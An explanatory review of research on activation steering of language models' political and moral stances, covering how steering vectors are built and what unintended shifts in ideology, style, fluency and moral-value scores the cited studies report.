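# Side effects of steering a language model's political or moral stance

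## What is a steering vector, and what counts as a side effect?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it generates text. Researchers add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the intermediate results the model computes as it predicts the next word. The model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the user's prompt stay the same. A suitable vector can make the model refuse fewer requests or take a more conservative position on immigration.

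*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) popularised the technique. The team ran two one-word prompts, "Love" and "Hate", through a model, subtracted one set of intermediate results from the other, and added the difference back in while the model completed a sentence that began "I hate you because". This changed the completion from an insult to a declaration of love. Earlier methods had searched for steering vectors by optimisation, whereas this one needed a single subtraction. Steering also made the text less fluent. When the team steered OPT, an open model from Meta, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were much smaller on the newer Llama 3.

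### Layers, activations and the equation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result further. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) describes how each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than replacing that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares this sum with one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the more probable that token becomes. An "activation"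 is any of these internally computed vectors, whether it comes from the residual stream or from a single attention head.

Since each layer adds to the stream, whatever an experimenter adds also travels on to the later layers. The usual intervention is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, α is the coefficient, and h′ is the activation with which the model carries on. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, scale v to length one, so that α alone sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Practice varies on where in the text to push: Yu and colleagues do it at the final token, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, do it at every token of the prompt and the reply. The same α can also be a nudge at one layer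 and a shove at another, because activations differ in size, which is why careful studies report a relative dose.

### Three ways to get a direction

To make most steering vectors, an experimenter collects two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, records the model's activations for both, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. Yu and colleagues did this with about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation, using the residual stream at the last token. The smallest possible case has one text on each side, as in "Love" minus "Hate". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition, now a standard method, as the extension to many pairs. Averaging is meant to remove the effects of incidental wording.

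A lot depends on the second set. Yu and colleagues built some of their vectors for care by subtracting scenarios about the other foundations, and others by subtracting breaches of mere social convention, such as odd manners. Whatever all moral violations have in common should largely cancel in the former and survive in the latter. Both are vectors "for care", and there is no reason to expect identical side effects from them. (The same problem, under the name of the shared component, returns with vectors for ethical theories.)

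A steering vector can also come from a probe. Kim and colleagues asked each model for a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the members of the 116th Congress and the president) and recorded the activation x of every attention head. For each head, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the politician's ideology score as θ·x, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and sums the results. The weights θ have as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the best single head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the true scores of politicians left out of the fitting. The team then pushed generated text to the left or right by intervening on the most predictive heads rather than on the residual stream.

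Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and mean differences are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as arrays of the same length. A mean difference is a displacement from one point in activation space to another, while probe weights are a rule for measuring activations. If one rewrites the activations in new coordinates, so that h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av but probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw, so two arrays that were equal before may no longer be equal. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that adding its weights to the activations will change the property it measures.

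The remaining method starts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f is the feature's strength on the given text (zero for nearly all features), and b is a constant. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strong, and may then use its d as a steering vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that care split into separate clusters of features for physical suffering and for emotional distress.

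Results differ on how well such features steer. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, left them out of their experiments because earlier comparisons had found them weaker than other methods. But Yu and colleagues found that adding the combined direction of ten features moved moral questionnaire scores more than the mean-difference vector did in 17 of 20 combinations of model and moral foundation. Because they had picked those ten for their similarity to the mean-difference vector, the result is weak evidence that features found without labels steer better.

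### Why adding a direction should work at all

Steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, so moving along that direction gives more of the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". It traces the current use of the term to a 2022 paper on how networks represent many features in few dimensions.

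The hypothesis is false if it covers every concept, because some models represent the days of the week and the months in a circle, which no single direction captures. If it covers only some concepts, it is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one body of data. The choice of feature mattered in a case they discuss, where researchers trained a small model on the moves of the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board inside it. Linear probes for black and white stones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent. "Liberal" and "conservative" could also be convenient names for the wrong categories.

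There is fairly good evidence that language models represent American political ideology linearly. Kim and colleagues found that more flexible, non-linear probes predicted ideology barely better than linear ones in Llama-2-7b-chat (0.855 against 0.854) and Vicuna (0.872 against 0.861), and slightly worse in Mistral. Probes fitted only to politicians also predicted the slant of news outlets. These results show that an observer can recover ideology from the activations. Lee and colleagues insist that whether the model uses that information when it writes is a separate question. Answering it requires an intervention such as steering, and the result is less conclusive if the intervention changes many other things along with ideology.

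### A worked example

Let s be a direction for some political stance and m a direction for positive sentiment, both of length one and both at the same layer. The reading of a property is the projection of the activation onto its direction, so the sentiment reading is m·h. For vectors of length one, m·s is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. Suppose it is 0.3, and add 4 units of stance:

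m·h′ = m·(h + 4s) = m·h + 4 × 0.3 = m·h + 1.2

The stance reading goes up by 4, as intended, and the sentiment reading goes up by 1.2, although the experimenter wasn't trying to change sentiment. A cosine of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap in a space of 1,600 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in the older model GPT-2-XL, because two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of around 0.025, positive or negative.

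Overlap between directions is one source of side effects, but it is a poor guide to their size. The sum is exact only at the layer where the push takes place. Later layers transform the stream non-linearly, and they may amplify the extra 1.2, cancel it, or turn it into something else before it affects the text. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in three models and measured how each changed the scores on 67 behaviours. The cosine between directions accounted for at most 19 per cent of the variation in those effects, and the best refinement they tried accounted for 23 per cent. The arithmetic also implies that steering sentiment should move stance exactly as much as steering stance moves sentiment, but the measured effects between pairs of behaviours were often asymmetric.

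### How researchers measure a stance

Four instruments from political science, psychology and the internet recur in the experiments.

DW-NOMINATE, the ideology score that Kim and colleagues used, places members of the US Congress on a map according to their recorded votes. Two legislators sit close together when their voting records are similar, according to Voteview's *About the project* page. The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* cautions that party pressure and constituents' demands probably also affect legislators' positions on the map.

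The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It returns two coordinates between −10 and 10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). The scoring rule is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it almost perfectly from 372 sets of random answers.

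Moral foundations questionnaires measure how relevant respondents consider various concerns to right and wrong, and how far they agree with moral statements. The original has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (often called purity). *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. American liberals tend to score slightly higher on care and fairness, and conservatives higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity, so steering a model on a moral value could plausibly shift its politics as well.

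The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite each other. Schwartz (2022) names power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as conflicts that people feel nearly everywhere. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures all ten values. If the theory applies to steering, raising one value should lower the opposite one.

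A model can answer such a questionnaire without writing anything. Yu and colleagues average the ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to that answer, so the score can change even if the most probable answer stays the same.

### What counts as a side effect

Ong and colleagues define a side effect as any change in a behaviour other than the one they steered. This definition is sensible, but some of the changes it covers matter much more than others.

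One side effect is movement in a related stance, as when a vector for lower taxes also hardens the model's views on immigration. Goyal and Daumé would call this a failure of control specificity, meaning that a related property changed when it should have stayed the same. In their example, a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Intended effects and side effects are harder to separate in politics. If the vector is labelled "conservative", the experimenter may want views on taxes and immigration to move together. The shift on immigration counts as a fault only under the narrower label "lower taxes".

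A change in an unrelated trait is easier to recognise as a side effect. For example, expressing a view about taxation doesn't require more formal prose. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) examines changes in how formal a text is and how it is organised. It points out that studies generally look for side effects with a single perplexity score, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. A fluent paragraph would pass this check even if it were in the wrong register.

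Steering can also make the model repeat itself, become incoherent or make arithmetic mistakes. Goyal and Daumé discuss this under the term "general specificity" and test it with perplexity, a general knowledge exam and school mathematics problems. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence fell to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers prompted the model for the same traits. Scores for stance or tone mean little when the text is this incoherent.

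The last possibility is that only the score has moved. Debevc and colleagues show how easily this can happen on the Political Compass Test. Random answers average out at the centre of the map, while agreeing with every statement can move a model toward an edge, because the test scores agreement as a political position. Switching one economic answer from one extreme to the other shifts the coordinate by 1.11 points on average. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which answers flipped without any steering, under a forced multiple-choice format and again under slight rewording. Most models start out on the libertarian left, so a vector that only made their answers more random would pull their scores toward the centre, which would look like a successful push to the right. A vector that made a model more agreeable could also shift its score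 without changing its opinions. Comparison with a random vector would not expose this second error, since a random vector has no particular tendency to produce agreement. Pairs of statements that put the same issue in opposite terms would expose it, because a model that has really changed its view should accept one and reject the other.

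## What else changes when a political direction is added?

Before steering with their left-right probes, Kim and colleagues tested them by shuffling the ideology scores among the 552 politicians and fitting the probes again. The best rank correlation fell from about 0.85 to about 0.15, so the probes could not fit just any labels. The team also tested the probes on 400 American news outlets. The 32 best attention heads together reached a correlation with published slant ratings of 0.798 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. The training data contained no outlets, so the probes must have picked up something broader than a list of politicians and their scores.

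However, the Llama-2 probes capture an American version of political stance. On 411 parties in other countries, their correlation was only 0.531. It was 0.845 or higher in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but negative in some countries.

### One push, nine issues

To steer, the team changed the output x of each chosen attention head to

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ holds that head's probe weights and σ is the standard deviation of its activations. A positive α pushes to the right. The push applied at every token the model generated, in the 16 to 96 heads that best predicted ideology. The prompt asked for a statement about an issue and started the reply with "I believe that", which made it hard for the model to avoid taking a side. Three models, nine issues, six numbers of heads and seven values of α gave 1,134 essays, one for each combination.

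GPT-4o rated the political slant of every essay on a seven-point scale. Ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) also rated 21 of the Llama-2 essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring, but the check was small and covered essays from only one model.

When Kim and colleagues steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering therefore works, but in Mistral and Vicuna it leaves most of the variation between essays unexplained. It moved all nine issues in the expected direction. Immigration and abortion responded most reliably, free speech and trust in science least. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because stances on immigration and abortion range more widely. The experiment had no single-issue vector, so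 it can't show whether one issue would move alone.

Steering the model to the left produced much longer essays on gun control and climate change than steering it to the right. The paper suggests that liberals and conservatives may argue in different styles, but it is also possible that steering to the right cuts the writing short. In a separate test about the 2023 strike by American car workers, the leftward essay filled a paragraph, while the rightward one was a single sentence that called the strike unnecessary. The rating prompt did not tell GPT-4o to allow for length, and a short, blunt statement may look more extreme than a long one with the same opinion.

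The published examples also show unrequested changes in content. With α at 20, an essay on same-sex marriage says that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice, and then that, according to the Bible, marriage is between a man and a woman. Steering introduced religion and made the essay contradict itself. An essay on immigration at the same strength ends by rejecting "socialism or globalism", neither of which was in the prompt.

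At steering strengths (α) beyond ±30, fewer than 40 per cent of each model's essays were coherent in all three models. At −50, Mistral kept repeating the phrase "or are not able to work". The effect on slant also depended on which layers were steered. In Llama-2, steering the heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 between α and slant, while steering those in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. One head in layer 26 predicts politicians' ideology at 0.84, almost as well as the best head in the model, so accurate prediction at a layer did not guarantee that steering there would change the slant.

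### Judging and voting

A user who steers a model's political stance may still want it to do other work impartially. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) fitted the same kind of probe to Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B and gave the steered models three other tasks.

In the first test, the model labelled 240 policy statements as liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 members of Congress. Llama-2 labelled most of them conservative when steered strongly left, and the overwhelming majority liberal when steered strongly right. Zhang compares this to a person whose own position has shifted and who now sees everyone else as further away. Qwen mostly behaved the same way, but Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite and labelled more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang interprets this to mean that Llama-3.1 does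 not separate its own leaning from the leaning it detects in a text. Steering left may also just have made the word "liberal" more likely, whatever the question.

The correlations behind these results are high, up to 0.99 in absolute value for Llama-2. But each one relates seven values of α to seven average labels, so it shows how consistent the trend was and doesn't measure how far the labels moved.

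In the second task, the prompt told the model to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether it would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Zhang kept α within ±20 here because ±30 often made the text unreadable. With the liberal prompt, every model chose Biden almost regardless of steering. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama-3.1 shifted as expected, Qwen hardly changed, and Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. Zhang concludes that voting may depend on something other than the direction that governs political prose. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that the words "as a liberal" nearly settle the answer and leave the vector little to change, but that doesn't explain why Llama-2 shifted in the opposite direction.

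In the last task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral. When steered left, it added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a sentence about transgender pupils and presented the result as neutral. When steered right, it produced an incoherent rewrite of the same sentence. According to classifications by OpenAI's GPT-5, the rewrites shifted in the direction of the steering in both cases, despite the instruction to be neutral.

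Zhang reports that steering models to the right often made their text less fluent, while steering them to the left did not, and suspects that training has shaped the models unevenly. The evidence for this difference in fluency is weak because it comes from sample texts rather than a fluency score. If the difference is real, it may be partly because the models already lean left. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, all three models wrote somewhat liberal essays without steering, so steering to the right moves a model away from the kind of text it usually writes.

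### Style that comes with the party

Changes in tone may also come from the texts that define the direction. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a partisan direction into features. The direction came from a probe fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. On 83 of 84 new prompts, one feature added the most to the partisan score, and it had no particular policy content. The 20 tweets on which it was strongest shared a format, with numbered points, cited sources and the language of official investigations, but their subjects ranged from Hamas to fentanyl. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20.

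In this collection, formal writing and Republican authorship tend to go together, so a probe that separates the parties will pick up some of both. Steering with it will change the politics and also add some formality, though probably only a little, since the feature contributes about 0.03 to an average score of 0.169.

An earlier study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), steered the instruction-tuned version of the same model along the whole partisan direction. Tam reports that this usually intensified partisan content but sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, or the reverse. The register also changed, and the model invented political authorities. The invented authorities are the most worrying effect, because readers can discount an obvious slant more easily than a fictitious expert.

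Adding narrower directions did less damage but also had less political effect. Tam added single features, such as one for attacks on Joe Biden, while the base and instruction-tuned models completed 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-tuned model still described them in balanced terms. Neither model changed its advice on cooking a steak, so in this small test the effect did not spread to an unrelated subject. Tam concludes that alignment training has cut the link between partisan features and the text. However, adding the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as adding the whole direction at equal strength, so adding more of the feature might still change what the instruction-tuned model writes.

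### The same vector in five languages

The experiments described so far were in English. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) built a liberal-conservative vector from English texts by subtracting mean activations, and used it to steer 256 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave the model the Political Compass Test in five languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions. In English, steering moved the model's position in the intended direction under every wording. The vector also worked in the other four languages.

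The number of irrelevant or missing answers differed greatly between languages. This table gives the average number out of the test's 62 propositions, with α at 25.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

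A test in English alone would have missed almost all of this. In Turkish, the liberal score rests on fewer than half of the propositions, so comparing it with the unsteered score means comparing less than half of the questionnaire with nearly all of it. Turkish answers broke down under the liberal push and Romanian answers under the conservative one, so there is no common pattern by ideology either. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the model had different amounts of training data for each language, which could explain why English is robust, but not why the direction of the push matters so much in Turkish and Romanian.

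### Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports the best-known case of steering on one political issue changing a model's position on another. It describes experiments with 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced. The features were chosen from millions because they seemed related to social bias or political ideology. The experiments tested whether the features' labels, which came from the texts on which they were active, predicted the effects of steering.

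To find a safe range of strengths, the team first varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam, and on a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The same range held for all 29 features. At a factor of 12, the model responded to an unfinished sentence about a nurse with remarks about men in elementary school teaching. The units are Anthropic's own, so ±5 here can't be compared with ±30 in the attention-head experiments.

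Within the safe range, the team gave the model multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration, sampled ten answers to each, and counted how often it chose the conservative option. The results fit the features' labels well. As the steering factor rose from −5 to 5, the feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. The feature for left-wing ideologies lowered them by 47 points and cut anti-immigration answers from 25 per cent to almost none.

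Turning up the anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although the feature did not appear to be active on texts about immigration. The immigration feature raised them by only 3.9 points. Similarly, in a test of social bias, a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the texts on which a feature is active are an unreliable guide to its effect when turned up.

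The "pro-life, anti-abortion" feature influenced political answers more than the immigration feature did, which is not very surprising because it represents a political stance, while the immigration feature represents a topic. According to Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, the immigration feature responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. People discuss that idea to reject it as well as to endorse it.

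In the appendix, the team also compared steering with prompting. They told the model to hold one of five views on abortion, or one of five on immigration, and then asked it the questions on both issues.

| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers (%) | Anti-immigration answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05 | 40.85 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings on abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
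| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.45 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05 | 48.45 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced on immigration | 50.65 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85 | 51.9 |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Prompts about one issue also clearly changed answers on the other, so this side effect is not unique to adding vectors. Switching from one "generally" prompt on abortion to the other raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35. The anti-abortion feature changed anti-immigration answers a little under half as much as anti-abortion answers (21.6 versus 50). Anthropic concluded that prompting and steering were about equally specific in these limited tests.

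### Does a score in the middle mean neutrality?

Another feature in the experiment represented political neutrality. Turning it up raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent, and that of anti-immigration answers by 24 percentage points. Anthropic took 50 per cent to indicate neutrality on abortion. But if each question has two possible answers, random answers would also average 50 per cent, just as random answers to the Political Compass test average out at its centre. A model might score 50 per cent because it is evenly split between the two answers on every question, because it firmly takes the conservative side on half of them, or because its answers no longer depend on the content of the questions.

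The knowledge exam is evidence against a general breakdown, because the model could still read questions and pick correct answers at these strengths. Its answers to opinion questions may be more fragile, however, since they depend only on the model's own leaning. Steering too weak to change its answer about a fact it knows could still override a mild preference.

The prompting results give some reason to suspect that disruption explains some of these side effects. Anti-immigration answers rose from 16.3 to 40.85 per cent when the prompt changed from general to strong support for abortion rights, although stronger support should, if anything, make the model friendlier to immigrants. Balanced, cautious and strongly hostile prompts about immigration all gave results within two points of 50 per cent on abortion questions. An emphatic instruction about one subject seems able to make answers about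 another closer to random. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, which would also have brought them near 50 per cent if they started at about 25 per cent. Disruption can't explain the left-wing feature's effect this way, because that feature moved answers away from 50 per cent, almost to zero.

The ten samples for each question could help to separate these explanations. An even split on nearly every question would suggest indifference or guessing. If all ten answers agreed on each question but favoured different sides on different questions, that would suggest a mixture of firm views. Swapping the order of the options would then show whether the model was guessing by position. The Asian food feature, one of the 29, would make a good control because it is irrelevant to politics. If it also moved political answers toward 50 per cent, there would be much less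 reason to attribute that shift to the neutrality feature specifically.

Similar doubts apply to studies that deliberately steer toward the centre of the Political Compass. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) steered versions of DeepSeek and Mistral in English, Urdu and Punjabi, with separate vectors for the economic and social axes. Vectors combined from several layers cut social bias by about half but economic bias by less than 5 per cent. The bias measure counted words from two opposing lists for each axis, for example "equality" and "justice" against "heritage" and "family values", and divided the difference between the counts by the total. A reply with none of the listed words therefore scores as perfectly neutral, even if it makes no sense. The paper's quality score penalises replies that are very short, very long, repetitive or without a grammatical sentence,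 but a fluent reply on the wrong subject would pass. Even on this score, quality fell for Punjabi prompts on economics. The paper also reports some entanglement between the two axes but gives no figure for it.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, aligned the vectors of different languages with English before steering, and steered less strongly whenever the model's next-word prediction was uncertain. The average stance in Portuguese went from −2.49 to −0.78, and in Zulu from 2.62 to 0.90. In all 32 languages listed, the average shrank to between 31 and 44 per cent of its original size, whether it started positive or negative. A push to the left or right would move every language in the same direction, so this must be a different kind of change. The confidence intervals around the averages also narrowed by roughly a third to a half. Each average still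 covered the same 62 statements, so the individual answers had evidently moved closer together.

The steered model seems to have expressed milder opinions about everything, which may be what a developer wants from a chatbot. The change could also come partly from how stance was measured. The stance score multiplies a classifier's confidence in its label by 5 or 10, and vaguer or more muddled text would lower that confidence.

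### Clustered opinions or poor specificity?

There are two main possible explanations for why steering a model on abortion also shifts its opinions on immigration. The first is that the model has learned how American opinions cluster, so steering one opinion also shifts those that usually accompany it. Kim and colleagues cite research on "partisan sorting", which holds that Americans' party identity and policy preferences, including their views on economic policy, abortion and the environment, increasingly line up on one left-right axis. Learning this pattern would help a model predict American text. The second explanation is that the vector is imprecise and shifts many opinions whether or not they usually go together.

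Under either reading, a user who wanted to change only the model's view of abortion has changed more than that. If the first reading is right, survey data would predict the side effects, and a cleaner vector might not remove them. If the second is right, a cleaner vector should help.

Some of the evidence favours clustering. The two "generally" prompts on abortion moved immigration answers half as far as abortion answers, and the corresponding prompts on immigration moved abortion answers 0.47 times as far as immigration answers. A correlation between the two opinions would produce similar ratios like these, although the pull toward 50 per cent makes the figures hard to trust. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2 a summary of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to promote nuclear power that had support in both American parties and was too recent for the training data. In their published examples, the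 model supported the law when steered left, when steered right and when not steered. Only the reasons changed, from climate and disadvantaged communities on the left to dependence on Russia and China on the right. If steering changed opinions indiscriminately, there would be no reason to expect it to preserve the one position on which the parties agreed, but these examples are only three texts.

Zhang's voting results suggest the opposite. Ideology and presidential choice are among the most closely linked things in American politics, yet the vector shifted that choice only weakly, or in the wrong direction in Llama-2. The prompts already named the voter's ideology, which may have weakened the effect, but a model that accurately represented American opinion should still have shown this link more readily than any other.

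Abortion and immigration are a poor pair for deciding between the two readings, because both readings predict that the model's views on them will shift together. Only the size of the shift could help, and to interpret it we would need to know how much more likely Americans who oppose abortion are than other Americans to oppose immigration. Abortion and gun control have the same problem.

Better pairs combine a partisan issue, such as immigration, with one on which the parties hardly differ, such as daylight saving time. If opinions about daylight saving time move as much as opinions about immigration, clustering can't be the explanation. Here too, each statement would need an opposite ("admit more immigrants" and "admit fewer") to detect a general tendency to agree.

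It would also be useful to test speakers whose opinions don't follow the usual political groupings. American Catholic bishops oppose abortion and defend immigrants, while many libertarians favour both gun rights and open borders. If a researcher asks a model to write as a bishop and turns up the anti-abortion feature, a model that has learned how opinions combine should still express sympathy for immigrants. If the vector bluntly shifts conservative opinions together, that sympathy should fade, as it did in Claude 3 Sonnet. The same test could pair abortion with taxation, using voters from countries where religious conservatives favour a generous welfare state.

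## Does steering one moral value move other values and political ideology?

Moral values allow a stricter test than abortion and immigration, because psychologists have specified which values should rise together and which should conflict. They have also studied how moral values relate to political ideology. A researcher can therefore steer a model toward one value, such as care, and compare the changes in its other values and its ideology with a prediction made in advance.

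### Five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind, using seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. For each moral foundation, they took the vector defined against breaches of social convention, added it at seven relative doses from −0.2 to 0.2, and measured the model's score for the same foundation on the MFQ-2.

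In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose with the dose in a nearly straight line. Both exceptions (care and authority) came from the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. The team tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those that passed a test of linearity, so this result shows only that nearly every combination has at least one layer where steering works this way. A linear effect can also be very small. For the base version of Mistral, the slope was 0.13, so the largest dose would move a score by about 0.03 on a five-point scale. For the instruction-tuned version, the slope was 2.62, so the same dose would move a score by about half a point.

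Steering also moved some foundations more than others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering of a given strength moved the care score almost six times as far as the authority score, and the loyalty score only a little farther than the authority score.

In the four models tested, the combinations of ten sparse features usually moved scores further than the whole vectors did. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also moved authority and loyalty, on which the whole vectors had little effect. Yu and colleagues suspect that alignment training has partly merged these two foundations with social convention, so that a vector defined against convention misses some of the signal. The features may also have a stronger effect overall, since at the largest dose they lowered this model's score on a knowledge exam by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the whole vector.

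Neither result shows that steering changed only the targeted foundation, because the team scored each vector only on its own foundation. A care vector that raised all five scores equally would have looked just as successful. Steering loyalty could plausibly also move authority, and vice versa, because all 14 models barely separate the two.

### From care and authority to Schwartz's values

To test whether steering affects more than the moral foundations, Yu and colleagues built a different vector that contrasts care scenarios with authority scenarios. A positive dose pushes the model toward care and a negative dose pushes it toward authority. They argue that the original care vector was unsuitable because it makes answers more or less concerned with care without setting care against authority.

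They then chose the layer where this vector best widened the gap between the care and authority scores on the MFQ-2, and used that layer for the rest of the test. At each of the same seven doses, the model rated the 21 items of a short Portrait Values Questionnaire. The team subtracted the model's average rating across the questionnaire from its score for each value, a standard correction for respondents who rate everything highly. The model also rated its political views from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The team fitted a straight line to each outcome and checked whether it sloped in the predicted direction.

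Steering a model toward care should raise its scores for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), and lower its scores for tradition and conformity. It should also raise the broader self-transcendence score, lower the broader conservation score, and make the model's answer about politics more liberal.

The six Schwartz outcomes sloped in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent), but ideology did in only 4 of 14 models. In the table, a negative ideology slope means that pushing the model toward care made its answer more liberal, as predicted.

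| Model | Base: Schwartz signs right (of 6) | Base: ideology slope | Instruction-tuned: Schwartz signs right (of 6) | Instruction-tuned: ideology slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | +0.156 | 6 | +0.061 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 6 | +0.189 | 6 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | −0.683 | 5 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 | −0.593 | 5 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 | −0.672 | 3 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | +0.145 | 2 | +0.136 |
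| Mistral 7B | 0 | +0.085 | 6 | −0.260 |

The 84 cases provide much less evidence than 84 independent results would. Self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence, and conservation combines tradition and conformity with security. Without these two aggregates, steering succeeds in 43 of 56 cases (77 per cent), so the success rate is similar but based on a third fewer cases. The remaining values also depend on each other, because after the correction for average ratings some can rise only if others fall.

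It is safer to count models. Ten have most of their Schwartz signs right, three have most of them wrong, and one is evenly split. If the models were independent, chance would produce a result this good about one time in twenty, but some are versions of the same model, so they are not independent. Counting signs also ignores size, so a benevolence slope of +0.001 in one Qwen2.5 base model counts as much as +0.982 in another. In the paper's defence, most of the failures are in models that the vectors hardly steered, so those models can't show what follows from a change in care.

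Steering toward care may have raised security in six models, which the combined conservation score would not show. The published slopes imply this rise if the team used Schwartz's usual scoring, which averages tradition, conformity and security. In one of the six, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tradition and conformity both fell steeply. Schwartz's theory groups security with those two values, so it should have fallen too.

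### Why did ideology not follow?

Yu and colleagues' results for ideology don't support the claim in their main text that their interventions "reliably modulate theoretically related psychological constructs, such as political ideology". Four models moved as predicted, six moved the opposite way, and four showed no change to three decimal places.

A narrower claim has more support, because the largest shifts were in the predicted direction. The three Qwen2.5 base models had slopes of about −0.6 to −0.7, while the largest slope in the opposite direction was 0.189. But even in the most responsive model, going from the strongest push toward authority to the strongest push toward care changed the answer by only about 0.27 points on the seven-point scale.

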